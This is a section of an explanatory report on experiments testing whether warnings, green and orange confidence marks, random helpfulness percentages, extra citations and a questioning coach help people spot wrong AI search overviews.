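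### Warnings, confidence marks and links

A useful warning would make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, because one that made them doubt all answers equally could do more harm than good. If 91 of every 100 Overviews are correct and a warning leads people to reject one answer in ten at random, they will reject about ten correct answers for each wrong one.

Google's notice that "AI responses may include mistakes" is a general warning, and there seems to be no published test of whether it helps readers spot a wrong Overview. Li and Aral tested a longer explanation, adapted from Google's own, which described how the system works and included a warning that it can misinterpret or misstate facts. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because most of the text described safeguards.

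The same experiment tested marking statements green if they had support and orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. The marks lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points below answers with both colours. Li and Aral conclude that such marks lower trust whether the system's confidence is high or low. But no group saw only green marks, so the experiment can't show how a sign of high confidence alone affects trust.

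Lower trust may have been the right response to the orange statements, but people rated whole answers, so the ratings can't show whether they doubted the marked statements or everything around them. The marks also didn't seem to encourage checking, since people who saw them spent about five seconds less on each page.

Evidence from shopping is more encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment in which people chose cars with an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong product details, and the researchers tested highlighting as a remedy. Li and Aral cite earlier work on product searches as evidence that highlighting can alert shoppers to misleading information. Highlighting may be easier to act on for a car's fuel economy, a single number that a buyer can look up, than for a claim about gun control.

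People also respond to signals that contain no information. Li and Aral told some participants what percentage of users had found answers on the topic helpful, but chose the numbers at random. Low percentages reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones. A helpfulness score beside an Overview could therefore mislead people if it reflected popularity rather than accuracy.

More links might lead to more checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58% of people who saw five citations per answer hovered over at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Accidental hovers may explain some of the difference, because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citations than a single one. No published experiment seems to have tested whether Google's newer links within the text lead more people to check claims against the linked pages.

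The most ambitious remedy was the coach in Bink and colleagues' experiment, which did not answer the medical question but asked people how they would judge a source or where else they could look. Nearly everyone in the group used it, for about three minutes on average. Their share of correct answers was nine percentage points higher than that of the group shown the wrong overview without the coach, but with fewer than a hundred people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

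The coach may also have used up the time and patience that people needed for checking. Only 42% of its users opened a search result, compared with 64% of those who saw the wrong overview without it. Some said it had made them think, but others found its questions tedious, and one told it, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you".
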